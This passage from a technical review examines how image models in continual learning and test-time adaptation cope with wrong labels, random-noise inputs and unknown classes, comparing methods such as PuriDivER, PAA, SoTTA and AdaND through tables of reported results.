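| Image labelled "truck" | Loss | Similarity | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Truck at night | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Car | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

With $\alpha=0$, the learner deletes the car and would delete the truck at night next. With $\alpha=0.5$, it still deletes the car but would delete the truck at night last of the three. With $\alpha=0.6$, it deletes an ordinary truck and keeps the car, because nothing else in the memory looks like the car.

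The experiments show the same sudden change. On CIFAR-10 with 20% or 40% wrong labels, purity was above 95% with $\alpha=0.5$ and below 50% with $\alpha=0.6$. Random sampling would have given a purity of about 80% or 60%, so a learner that puts too much weight on diversity actively collects wrong labels. Accuracy followed purity:

| $\alpha$ | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
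| 0.1 | 57.4 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| 0.3 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 47.1 |
| 0.6 | 29.5 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| 1.0 | 26.1 | 19.4 | 19.3 |

With 20% or 40% wrong labels, the right amount of diversity added 2 or 3 points compared with near-total emphasis on purity, but slightly too much diversity lost more than 25. If the designer doesn't know how noisy the labels are, it seems safer to clean too strictly than too loosely, at least when the errors are random.

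PuriDivER sets $\alpha$ automatically, to half of $\min(1/\bar\ell,\,1)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss on the current batch. An average loss of 2 gives 0.25, and $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.5. PuriDivER also treats stored images differently depending on how reliable their labels seem. It keeps labels with a low loss. If the loss is high but the model's prediction is confident, it blends the label with the prediction. It uses the remaining images without labels, training the model to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.

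Bang and colleagues compared PuriDivER with a random memory and with Rainbow Memory, which selects for diversity. They also combined Rainbow Memory with DivideMix, a method for cleaning labels in ordinary training. Food-101N is a collection of food photographs from the web, about 20% of which have wrong labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | 40% | 60% | WebVision | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
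| Random memory | 54.5 | 39.2 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Rainbow Memory | 57.1 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 23.1 | 11.7 |
| Rainbow Memory + DivideMix | 61.3 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 18.2 | 9.2 |
| PuriDivER | 61.3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 13.4 |

PuriDivER's lead is large when many labels are wrong at random, but only 1 to 3 points on the real collections. DivideMix helped on CIFAR-10 but hurt on both real collections, as SPR's filter did on WebVision. Random errors seem to make cleaning look better than it is, probably because a random wrong label is usually far from the correct one and so easy to spot.

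These accuracies aren't comparable with SPR's because Bang and colleagues use blurry tasks, in which about a tenth of each task's images come from classes that mainly belong to other tasks, so the learner keeps seeing some images from old classes. They also compare the two methods on separate tasks, where PuriDivER reached 60.9% on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, against SPR's 43.0%. They gave PuriDivER a memory of 1,000, a fair match for SPR's two stores of 500. But the SPR scores are identical to those in the original SPR paper, so Bang and colleagues apparently didn't rerun it, and differences in training may explain part of the gap.

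### Images with no correct label to restore

Both methods work best when the correct class is one the model knows, which isn't the case with open-set noise. In *Prototypes as Anchors*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that in continual learning the correct class may arrive later. If a picture of a pedestrian is labeled "car" during the camera's first task, which covers only cars and trucks, the learner has no correct label to give it yet. Li and colleagues call this unseen closed-set noise, and reserve "open-set" for images such as the deer, whose class never arrives. Until the pedestrian class arrives, though, the learner faces the same problem with both images.

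Methods that repair labels fail on images from unknown classes because they can only choose among the known ones. If PuriDivER stores a deer with the label "cyclist", the high loss correctly marks the label as suspicious. But if the model confidently predicts "truck", PuriDivER moves the label towards "truck", which is also wrong, and trains on it. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of SPR, but it seems weaker because SPR rejects suspicious images instead of relabelling them. SPR would be more likely to fail if many deer had the label "cyclist", since they could form their own cluster.

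Li and colleagues' method, Prototypes as Anchors (PAA), can keep an image's label, replace it, or discard the image. It averages the features of each class in the memory to get a prototype, and treats a label as correct if the image is close enough to the prototype of that class. For the other images, it measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in feature space. If this distance is short, the image probably belongs to a known class, so PAA gives it the label of the nearest prototype. Otherwise, PAA discards the image.

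In the open-set test, images from the last 20 classes of CIFAR-100 have labels from the other 80. Another 20%, 40% or 60% of the remaining labels are also wrong, so the "40%" column on the right has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% wrong labels in total. CNLL is a 2022 method that gives pseudo-labels to suspicious images.

| Method | No open-set images, 20% wrong | 40% | 60% | With open-set images, 20% wrong | 40% | 60% |
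|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuriDivER | 32.1 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| CNLL | 38.7 | 32.1 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| PAA | 40.2 | 35.4 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

PAA led CNLL by 1.5 to 3.3 points without open-set images and by 4.0 to 7.2 with them, as one would expect if discarding unknown images helps. But Li and colleagues didn't test removing only the neighbour step. Removing the whole cleaning process lowered PAA's score by 11.2 points with 20% wrong labels, whether or not there were open-set images, so most of the cleaning's benefit may come from ordinary label repair.

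The comparison with SPR is not fair. Li and colleagues say they reran every baseline, yet their CIFAR-100 scores for SPR match those in SPR's own paper, which used 20 tasks and a memory of 5,000, whereas PAA had 5 tasks and a memory of 2,000. They also list two of SPR's scores under the wrong kind of noise. Those scores are for random errors within groups of related classes.

Like other distance-based filters, PAA can fail when the network represents an unknown class much like a known one, and it might then relabel dogs as cats. When the filter works, it discards examples of pedestrians that the model will need in the next task. Setting these examples aside instead would keep them available.

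### Erasing errors, selecting by geometry, and averaging

Several newer methods don't try to detect wrong labels before they enter the memory. No one has yet fairly compared any of them with the filters above.

*ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lets the model learn from everything and then tries to remove the errors. After each task, the plug-in finds the training images whose features are most unusual for their labels. It adds a temporary class to the model, trains the model to put those images in it, and then deletes the class, which is meant to remove the wrong associations too.

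With elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-10, wrong labels lowered average accuracy on earlier tasks from 74.9% to 69.5%, and the plug-in raised it to 78.3%. CNLL reached 72.0% and SPR 73.9%. The plug-in needed about 70 seconds per task, while SPR needed about 20,000.

The model did better with wrong labels and the plug-in than with clean labels and no plug-in, so removing errors can't explain all of the gain. The plug-in also adds a term to the training loss, which may help regardless of the labels, but Cao and colleagues never ran it on clean data. Their "50%" label noise affects half the images in four of the ten classes, or only 20% of all labels. The test is also task-incremental, which makes it easier than the one SPR was built for.

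The results are less encouraging for replay learners. With the replay method DER++, the plug-in lowered accuracy on earlier tasks from 79.8% to 75.9% at 10% noise and from 73.8% to 67.7% at 30%. One possible reason is that erasing an error from the parameters doesn't remove the wrong label from the memory, so the model can relearn the error in the next round of replay. On WebVision, the plug-in raised accuracy on earlier tasks by less than 1 percentage point with each of the three methods that Cao and colleagues tried.

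Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *CARES*, choose what to store without using the learner's losses or predictions. A separate pretrained network, which never changes, turns each image into features. CARES divides the memory about equally among the classes, and within each class picks the set $\mathcal S$ that maximises

$$F(\mathcal S)=\sum_i \max_{j\in\mathcal S}\big[s_j\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big].$$

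Here $z_i$ is the feature list of candidate $i$, and sim is cosine similarity with negative values set to zero. The sum is large when every candidate has a similar image in the memory. The weight $s_j$ is low for isolated images and images in very crowded regions. A car labelled "truck" would often be isolated among the trucks, so the weight could keep some wrong labels out of the memory. It also avoids a circular problem in PuriDivER, where a model that has memorised a wrong label gives it a low loss, and the method then treats the label as correct.

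These are the final accuracies. BCSR is the strongest earlier selection method in the comparison, and it does use the learner's training signal.

| Selection | CIFAR-100, clean labels | With wrong labels | Tiny ImageNet, clean labels | With wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.99 | 58.76 | 42.11 | 37.14 |
| BCSR | 61.60 | 60.70 | 44.13 | 40.72 |
| CARES | 61.59 | 62.12 | 49.49 | 49.37 |

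On CIFAR-100, the wrong labels barely affected even random selection, so that test provides little evidence of robustness. The Tiny ImageNet result looks much stronger, but CARES benefited indirectly from clean labels for the same classes, because Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet and the network was pretrained on ImageNet's labels. When Kim and colleagues used ImageNet-pretrained features in SPR's filter on CIFAR-10, the filter kept out wrong labels about as poorly as random selection. Shanbhag and colleagues compare CARES only with other selection methods, not with methods that clean labels, and they test label noise only when the learner knows the task.

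*FlatManifold* (Hisada and Tanaka, 2026) uses no filter. Its learner recognises 100 places from a robot's camera, with 40% of the training labels wrong at random. It transforms features from a pretrained network so that a linear model can separate the places more easily, then fits that model by least squares with a penalty on large weights. A second penalty, based on statistics of earlier features, is meant to limit forgetting.

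Averaging explains why this can tolerate random errors. The training target is 1 for the labelled place and −1 for every other place. Over many images of one place, the average target for the correct answer is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The errors are spread over 99 other places, so each of those has an average target of about −0.99, well below the correct place's 0.2.

Across eight later recording sessions, accuracy was between 22.9% and 44.7%. The same least-squares model without the transformation scored 2.7 to 8.5 points lower, and a linear model trained step by step with Adam, a standard optimiser, scored under 5%. Most of the lead over Adam therefore comes from least squares rather than the transformation. Hisada and Tanaka don't compare the method with any filter, report results with clean labels, or measure forgetting, so the experiment can't show that filtering is unnecessary.

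Averaging also gives much less protection against systematic errors. If 40% of the images of one place were labelled as the same wrong place, the average target would be 0.2 for the right place and −0.2 for the wrong one. Above 50%, the wrong place would have the higher target. Hisada and Tanaka name drifting position estimates and false matches between places as sources of wrong labels on real robots. Those errors would probably favour particular wrong places, unlike the random errors in their test.

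## Random noise and unrelated images during test-time adaptation

During test-time adaptation a model has no labels, so it can't learn from wrong ones, but it usually updates on every input. For a model using a driving camera, those inputs could include static from a loose cable. If half of the inputs are random pixels, the standard method ends up less accurate than a model that never adapted. A filter can prevent most of this damage, but in the main experiment on the subject it didn't help until the researchers also changed how the model updates.

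The standard method, TENT (2021), has two steps, and noise interferes with both. It first recalculates the statistics in the network's batch-normalisation layers from the incoming images, then trains a few parameters in those layers to make the model's predictions more confident.

### How noise shifts the batch statistics

The batch-normalisation layers that BOWL used to spot unusual inputs rescale each feature $x$ to

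$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. An ordinary deployed model uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that it stored during training. Fog changes the features, so the stored values no longer fit, and many adaptation methods use the mean and standard deviation of the current batch instead. If the batch contains only foggy road frames, this brings the features back to the range that the later layers expect.

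Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on road frames, and mean 4 and variance 1 on frames of static (the numbers are invented). In a batch with equal shares of both, the pooled mean is 2. The pooled variance is 5, with 1 from the variance within each group and 4 from the distance between their means. After normalization with these pooled values, the road frames have a mean of $(0-2)/\sqrt5=-0.89$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5=0.45$, but the next layer was trained on inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

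For a noise share $\pi$, the pooled mean is $4\pi$ and the pooled variance is $1+16\pi(1-\pi)$:

| Share of static in the batch | Pooled mean | Pooled variance | Road frames after rescaling: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.16 | −0.04 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 2.44 | −0.26 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | −0.89 | 0.45 |
| 67% | 2.67 | 4.56 | −1.25 | 0.47 |

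Many networks then set negative values to zero. If the feature follows a bell curve and $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, half of the road frames keep a positive value in a clean batch, but only 2.3% do in the half-static batch, so the feature practically disappears. Setting $\gamma=\sqrt5$ and $\beta=2$ would undo the shift exactly, but nothing in the training step is designed to find those values.

### How entropy minimisation treats noise

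That training step lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. For a batch of $n$ images and class probabilities $p_{i,k}$, the loss is

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i),\qquad H(p_i)=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\ln p_{i,k}.$$

Entropy is 0 if the model gives one class all the probability. *WISE-ATTA* explains that this loss is used because many changes in conditions make a model less confident without changing the class it predicts. For example, if fog lowers the probability of "truck" from 0.95 to 0.6, the right correction is to raise it again.

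The loss contains no label, and nothing in it depends on whether the image shows any of the classes. Its gradient makes this concrete. If a small step could change the model's score for each class directly, the score for class $k$ would move in proportion to

$$p_k\,(\ln p_k+H).$$

This is positive for every class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and negative for the others, so the leading class gains. Take a frame of static that the camera model finds slightly car-like, and a step of size 1:

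| | Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Change in score | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.10 | |
| Probability after | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.24 |

The same step would be useful if the image showed a car in fog, but with an image of static, it trains the model to classify static as a car. The step has no effect only when the model already gives one class a probability of 1, or in the unlikely case that all the classes have exactly equal probabilities.

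The update changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which the model uses for every image, so updating on random noise also changes its predictions for images of trucks. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, warns that errors can also accumulate gradually in the model's parameters when it relies heavily on its own noisy predictions.

### Half the stream is noise

Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, measured how much unrelated images harm test-time adaptation. They used CIFAR10-C, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under 15 types of corruption, at the highest of five severity levels. The source model was a ResNet18, a fairly small image network, trained on clean CIFAR-10. For each corruption, they shuffled an equal number of unrelated images in with the relevant ones and gave the mixed stream to the model in batches of 64. They scored accuracy on the relevant images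 only.

The unrelated images were CIFAR-100 photographs ("near"), MNIST's handwritten digits ("far") or random pixels. These are the accuracies, averaged over the 15 corruptions and three runs:

| Method | No unrelated images (%) | Near (%) | Far (%) | Random pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Batch statistics only | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| TENT | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
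| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 73.6 |
| SoTTA | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

On the clean stream TENT gained 23 points over the source model. With random pixels it lost all of that and another 5.6 points.

The second row recalculates the batch statistics without training anything. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses the same kind of method as a reference point for entropy minimisation. Here, comparing it with TENT helps to separate harm that comes through the statistics from harm caused by training. With random pixels, the statistics-only method lost 23.6 points and TENT lost 28.9, so most of the harm seems to come through the statistics. With CIFAR-100 photographs, the statistics-only method lost only 1.8 points while TENT lost 6.7, so for images that look much like the relevant ones, the harm comes mainly from the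 training step.

Another method in the comparison, LAME, adjusts the output probabilities without changing the network's parameters. It scored 55.9% on the clean stream and 54.9% with random pixels. Unrelated images therefore do little harm unless the model updates on them.

EATA's result is surprising because it extends TENT with a filter, adapting only to images that seem reliable and not redundant, and also has a defence against forgetting. It was the best method on the clean stream but by far the worst with random pixels. Its settings may be part of the explanation. Gong and colleagues kept each method's published settings, which gave EATA a learning rate of 0.005, compared with 0.001 for TENT. On CIFAR100-C, the hundred-class version of the test, EATA scored only 23.5% on the clean stream, 10 points below the source model. Something was therefore wrong before any noise was added, so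 EATA's collapse is poor evidence against filtering in general.

RoTTA updates the model from a small memory balanced across classes, and uses a slowly changing copy of the model to stabilise the updates. Unrelated photographs from CIFAR-100 appear to raise its accuracy from 75.5% to 77.7%, but nearly all of that gain comes from the low-contrast corruption, where accuracy rose from 57.2% to 84.8%. The photographs were uncorrupted and may have pulled RoTTA's statistics back towards normal.

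On CIFAR100-C the pattern was much the same, with photographs from ImageNet as the near images:

| Method | No unrelated images (%) | Near (%) | Far (%) | Random pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| TENT | 59.5 | 46.4 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| RoTTA | 48.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| SoTTA | 60.5 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 58.6 |

On ImageNet-C, the thousand-class version, TENT and the statistics-only method have identical average accuracies in every stream. This suggests that TENT's training step did almost nothing, so we can't use the comparison to judge entropy minimisation. SoTTA, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, reached 39.8% on the clean stream and 39.0% with random pixels, but only 27.9% with near images, so ordinary photographs of other things can be harder to handle than noise. On three of the 15 corruptions, SoTTA's accuracy with near images was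 0.5% or lower, below even the source model's.

### How much noise does it take?

A stream that is half static is extreme. A car whose camera produced one would be in a garage. Gong and colleagues also varied the number of random-pixel images on CIFAR10-C, with 10,000 relevant images each time:

| Random-pixel images | Share of the stream | Batch statistics only (%) | TENT (%) | RoTTA (%) | SoTTA (%) |
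|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.4 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| 5,000 | 33% | 64.9 | 68.1 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 54.8 | 52.1 | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| 20,000 | 67% | 42.5 | 25.0 | 72.9 | 78.6 |

When a third of the stream was random, TENT was still 10 points better than the source model and 3 points better than the statistics-only method, so its training step still helped. When half the stream was random, the training step was slightly harmful, and at two thirds it made results more than 17 points worse.

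The experiment did not include rates of 1% or 5%. In the invented example above, 1% static hardly changes the statistics, so this kind of damage is probably negligible at realistic rates. The training step is more worrying because its effects carry over from one batch to the next.

### SoTTA's memory and its cautious update

SoTTA tries to keep noise out of the update, and also to limit what the noise can do if it gets in. It trains on a memory of 64 images instead of the raw batch. A new image gets into the memory as follows:

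1. The model classifies the image. Its confidence is the highest class probability.
2. If the confidence is at or below a threshold $C_0$, SoTTA leaves the image out of the update. (The model still gives an answer for it.)
3. Once the memory is full, a new image has to replace an old one. If its predicted class is already the most common in the memory, it replaces a random image of that class. Otherwise it replaces a random image from whichever class is most common.

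Step 3 is there because Gong and colleagues noticed that the model's predictions for unrelated images are skewed toward certain classes, most of all for random pixels. If the model labels all static "bird", a memory of 64 images balanced across ten classes will hold six or seven images of static, or about 10%. In the invented example, reducing the share of static from 50% to 10% moves the mean of the road frames from −0.89 to −0.26.

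SoTTA also moves its batch statistics only a fifth of the way towards those of the memory at each update. If the stored mean is 0 and the memory's mean is 2, the new mean is 0.4. This protects the model against an occasional bad memory but not one that stays bad, because after five such updates the mean would be 1.34.

For the training step, SoTTA replaces plain entropy minimisation with a sharpness-aware version:

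$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;H(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\epsilon$ for a small change to them, of size at most $\rho$. The method looks for parameters whose entropy is low and stays low under the worst such change. For example, if one setting has an entropy of 0.10 that rises to 0.60 nearby, and another has 0.20 that rises only to 0.25, the sharpness-aware version selects the second, whereas plain minimisation would select the first.

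Finding the exact worst direction would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps. First, SoTTA computes the gradient $g=\nabla H(\theta)$ and takes a trial step uphill, $\hat\epsilon=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$. Then it computes the gradient again at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$, and applies that second gradient to the original parameters:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla H(\theta+\hat\epsilon),$$

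where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (The main text of the paper gives $\rho$ as 0.05 and the appendix as 0.5, which is awkward for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.)

Gong and colleagues argue that sharpness-aware entropy minimisation helps against noise because noisy images produce large gradients, and a smoother loss makes the model less sensitive to them. They tracked gradients over a stream of 10,000 relevant and 10,000 random-pixel images. Under plain entropy minimisation, the gradients from the random pixels soon shrank, which means the model was adapting to them, and its accuracy on relevant images fell. With the sharpness-aware version, those gradients stayed large and accuracy rose. These results support the claim that the sharpness-aware update resists noise, but not necessarily the explanation for why it does.

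### The filter fails on its own

The most useful experiment in the paper removes SoTTA's parts one at a time, on CIFAR10-C. The last column is the published average, which also includes a fifth stream with deliberately manipulated images:

| Version | No unrelated images (%) | Near (%) | Far (%) | Random pixels (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 34.9 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
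| Class balancing only | 66.4 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Threshold and balancing | 69.8 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Sharpness-aware update only | 82.6 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| Threshold and sharpness-aware update | 82.3 | 80.9 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| Balancing and sharpness-aware update | 82.2 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| All parts | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

The confidence threshold alone averaged 20.0% accuracy, against 57.7% for the source model without adaptation. Letting noise through can't be the only cause, because the threshold scored only 34.9% on the stream without noise. On that stream it still reached 88.7% for changed brightness, which the source model handles well, but about 10%, the same as guessing, for several corruptions that the source model handles poorly. This is probably because a model that does poorly on a corruption is confident about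 only a few classes, and training on those images alone makes it predict those classes for everything. Adding class balancing doubled accuracy on the stream without noise.

The sharpness-aware update did far better on its own, but it isn't a substitute for filtering either. With random pixels it scored 60.5%, barely above the source model, and the two filters added almost 20 points. The filters also seem to suit different inputs, since balancing helped more against random pixels, which the model tends to put in one class, and the threshold helped more against near images.

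Rejecting bad data and making the update robust are therefore only partly alternatives, at least here. The data left after rejection was narrow and unrepresentative, so the model needed a stable update to adapt to it without failing. The robust update could handle that data but not a large amount of random noise.

Keeping the memory from one update to the next also improves accuracy. When Gong and colleagues emptied it after each update, accuracy with random pixels fell from 80.0% to 65.7%, although the lower figure varied by several points between runs. Each new batch of 64 contains only about 32 relevant images, and not all of them pass the threshold, so the model has little to train on if the memory has been emptied.

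Combining a filter with a sharpness-aware update isn't enough by itself. SAR, an earlier method, has both, but its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 58.3% when the test data included random-pixel images. In a preliminary check by Gong and colleagues, SoTTA's threshold excluded 99.98% of the noisy images, while the looser filters in SAR and EATA excluded about a third.

Such a strict threshold is hard to set without labels, so nobody would know the right value for a new camera in advance. Gong and colleagues used 0.99 on CIFAR10-C, 0.66 on CIFAR100-C and 0.33 on ImageNet-C, because models spread their probability more thinly when there are more classes. They found that lower values let noise in and higher ones removed useful images.

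A confident prediction can also be wrong. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) checked which images an entropy filter selects on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The filter selected 28% of the test images, and the model had misclassified nearly half of those, even on the most generous reading of the figures. All the selected images were relevant, but entropy minimisation still made the model more confident in its mistakes.

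An ordinary OOD detector didn't solve the problem. Gong and colleagues put one called ODIN in front of each adaptation method and gave it an unfair advantage by choosing its threshold with labelled test data, but average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The one large gain was for EATA with random pixels (from 36.0% to 50.8%), while TENT gained less than 2 points on the same stream. ODIN was designed for a fixed model and for test images that look like the training images. Here the model kept changing and the relevant images were badly corrupted, so they probably looked out-of-distribution too.

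### A stronger model, and foreign images with the same corruption

Later tests make the damage look less inevitable. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) also used a CIFAR-10-C stream in which half the images were unrelated, but with a larger network trained to handle corruption and batches of 200. The unrelated images came from CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a set of house-number images, and had the same corruptions as the relevant ones. The source model scored 81.7%.

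| Method | No foreign images (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | House numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 87.9 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
| SoTTA | 87.7 | 86.9 | 86.3 |

TENT lost at most 2.7 points and stayed well above the source model, whereas it lost nearly 10 points with digits in Gong and colleagues' test. The better model and the larger batches may both have helped. The shared corruption probably did too, since foggy house numbers shift the batch statistics in some of the same ways as foggy trucks. Fog or blur would usually affect everything in a real camera's view, so this setup is the more realistic one for unknown objects. Li and Shelhamer didn't test static.

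They also found that SoTTA, by its own threshold, rejected only 68% of the house numbers and SAR rejected 9%, both far below 99.98%. A filter that works on one kind of noise may not work on another.

When the model adapted through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without being reset, TENT and SoTTA fell below the source model's accuracy of 18.2%, even without unrelated images. Adding unrelated images lowered accuracy further. TENT fell from 9.6% to 5.6% with photographs of other objects, and to 2.5% with textures.

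The same tests offer a way round the batch statistics. Group normalisation and layer normalisation calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ within a single image, so a frame of static can't shift the statistics for the road frame next to it. Li and Shelhamer ran SAR with each type, and raised the foreign share from 25% to 75%:

| Network | Normalisation | 25% foreign | 50% foreign | 75% foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
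| ResNet-50 | Batch | 29.6 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Group | 35.3 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Vision transformer | Layer | 54.4 | 53.7 | 55.6 |

Accuracy fell by 11 points with batch normalisation, by about 7 with group normalisation, and not at all with layer normalisation. The network with layer normalisation was a vision transformer, which is different from the others and much better, so normalisation can't explain all of the difference, but the order is as expected.

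Li and Shelhamer also sent the foreign images in separate batches, between batches of relevant ones, and concluded that methods are sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to separate ones. Their numbers don't support this very well. For the same overall share of foreign images, most methods scored about the same either way. OSTTA, for example, a method for streams with unknown classes, scored 38.3% with mixed batches and 37.8% with separate ones when half of the images were foreign, and 35.0% and 35.1% when three quarters were. When half were foreign, SAR with batch normalisation did much worse with separate batches (13.9%) than with mixed ones (26.3%). If contaminated statistics were the main problem, separating the batches should have helped a lot. With foreign images this similar to the relevant ones, the training step seems to matter more, as it did with the near images on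 CIFAR10-C.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, the captioned-image model that PACIL used for its labels, gives a cleaner test of the training step. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, used a version of CLIP with layer normalisation, so unrelated images couldn't contaminate any batch statistics. Its task was to classify relevant images and also to reject foreign ones. They ran each adaptation method in three ways: updating on relevant images only (which requires knowing the answer), on the images that passed a filter, and on everything. These are the results with CIFAR-10 as the relevant data, averaged over four foreign collections:

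| Method | Images in the update | Relevant images classified correctly (%) | Foreign images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | None | 82.6 | 91.1 |
| TENT | Relevant only | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| TENT | Filtered | 88.7 | 70.2 |
| TENT | All | 84.8 | 59.9 |
| SoTTA | Relevant only | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| SoTTA | Filtered | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| SoTTA | All | 89.5 | 82.2 |

TENT was more accurate than frozen CLIP on relevant images even when it updated on everything, but its ability to reject foreign images collapsed. The harm from noise therefore doesn't show up in accuracy on relevant images. That accuracy also overstates the benefit of adaptation, because a relevant image counts as wrong if the system rejects it. A model that becomes more confident about everything rejects less, so its accuracy can rise without it classifying any better.

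A perfect filter would have let TENT keep nearly all of its gain in accuracy and nearly all of CLIP's ability to reject. The real filter, which compared CLIP's confidence with an automatically adjusted threshold, did much worse.

Cao and colleagues tracked the failure using house numbers as the foreign images. At first the filter caught nearly all of them. The few that got through produced much larger gradients than relevant images, often ten times larger, and TENT's confidence on foreign images began to rise. The filter relied on that confidence, so it let more of them through. By the end the model could hardly tell the two kinds apart, and the gradients had shrunk because the model had fitted the noise. This is direct evidence of the feedback that was possible in BOWL's design, but that BOWL's experiment was too short to show.

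On harder tasks, it was often better not to adapt CLIP. With ImageNet as the relevant data, frozen CLIP classified 53.4% of the relevant images correctly and rejected 82.4% of the foreign ones. TENT had nearly the same accuracy (53.7%) but rejected only 64.1%, and SoTTA did little better (53.4% and 67.2%). On CIFAR-100, however, SoTTA raised accuracy from 47.5% to 59.2% and lowered the rejection rate by only 3 percentage points.

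Cao and colleagues' remedy, AdaND, keeps the classifier, CLIP, frozen and trains a separate detector to tell relevant images from irrelevant ones. The detector is a single linear layer on CLIP's image features. It is trained on the frozen model's decisions, so its mistakes can't affect its training labels. When Cao and colleagues trained the detector on its own labels instead, the combined score for accuracy and rejection on ImageNet fell from 73.1 to 41.3.

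With the frozen labels, AdaND classified 62.2% of the relevant ImageNet images correctly and rejected 88.7% of the foreign ones. The classifier never changed, so the whole 9-point gain in accuracy over frozen CLIP must come from wrongly rejecting fewer relevant images. This shows how much false rejections can lower accuracy, since frozen CLIP had been rejecting many images that it could classify correctly.

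AdaND also adds noise on purpose. When a stream contains only relevant images, a detector that expects two groups will still split them and reject some. Cao and colleagues therefore insert one image of random noise for every eight real ones, so that the detector always has noise to reject. This raised accuracy on a clean ImageNet stream from 37.5% to 64.0%.

A separate detector can also make adaptation safer. When TENT updated only on images that AdaND had accepted, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from AdaND's 89.3% to 93.6%, while the share of foreign images rejected fell from 97.8% to 94.3%. But most of the foreign images in these tests were easy to spot. On NINCO, a harder set of foreign images for ImageNet, AdaND with its added noise rejected only 55.7%, while frozen CLIP rejected 71.9%. Without the added noise, AdaND rejected 78.0% but classified slightly fewer relevant images correctly than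 frozen CLIP.

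## Unknown classes during test-time adaptation

A frame of static looks unlike everything else in the stream, but a deer in fog and a truck in fog both differ from the training images partly because of the fog. An unusual appearance is therefore no longer enough to show that an image falls outside the known classes. Researchers call this setting open-set test-time adaptation. The model has to classify known classes and reject unknown ones under the same new conditions.

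As with CLIP, making a model better at classifying known images can make it worse at detecting unknown ones. In Li and Shelhamer's test with corrupted house numbers, TENT and SoTTA both classified known images more accurately than the source model, but the AUROC for detecting unknown images fell from 0.78 to 0.70 with TENT and to 0.68 with SoTTA.

### Training on the unknowns

A filter would leave the deer out of the update. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, train on them instead, with the opposite goal. Their method, UniEnt, handles each batch in four steps:

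1. The frozen source model turns every image into features. The image's score is the highest cosine similarity between its features and any class prototype, for which UniEnt uses the weights of the final layer.
2. UniEnt fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores. The curve with the higher mean represents the known classes, and each image gets a probability $\pi$ of belonging to it.
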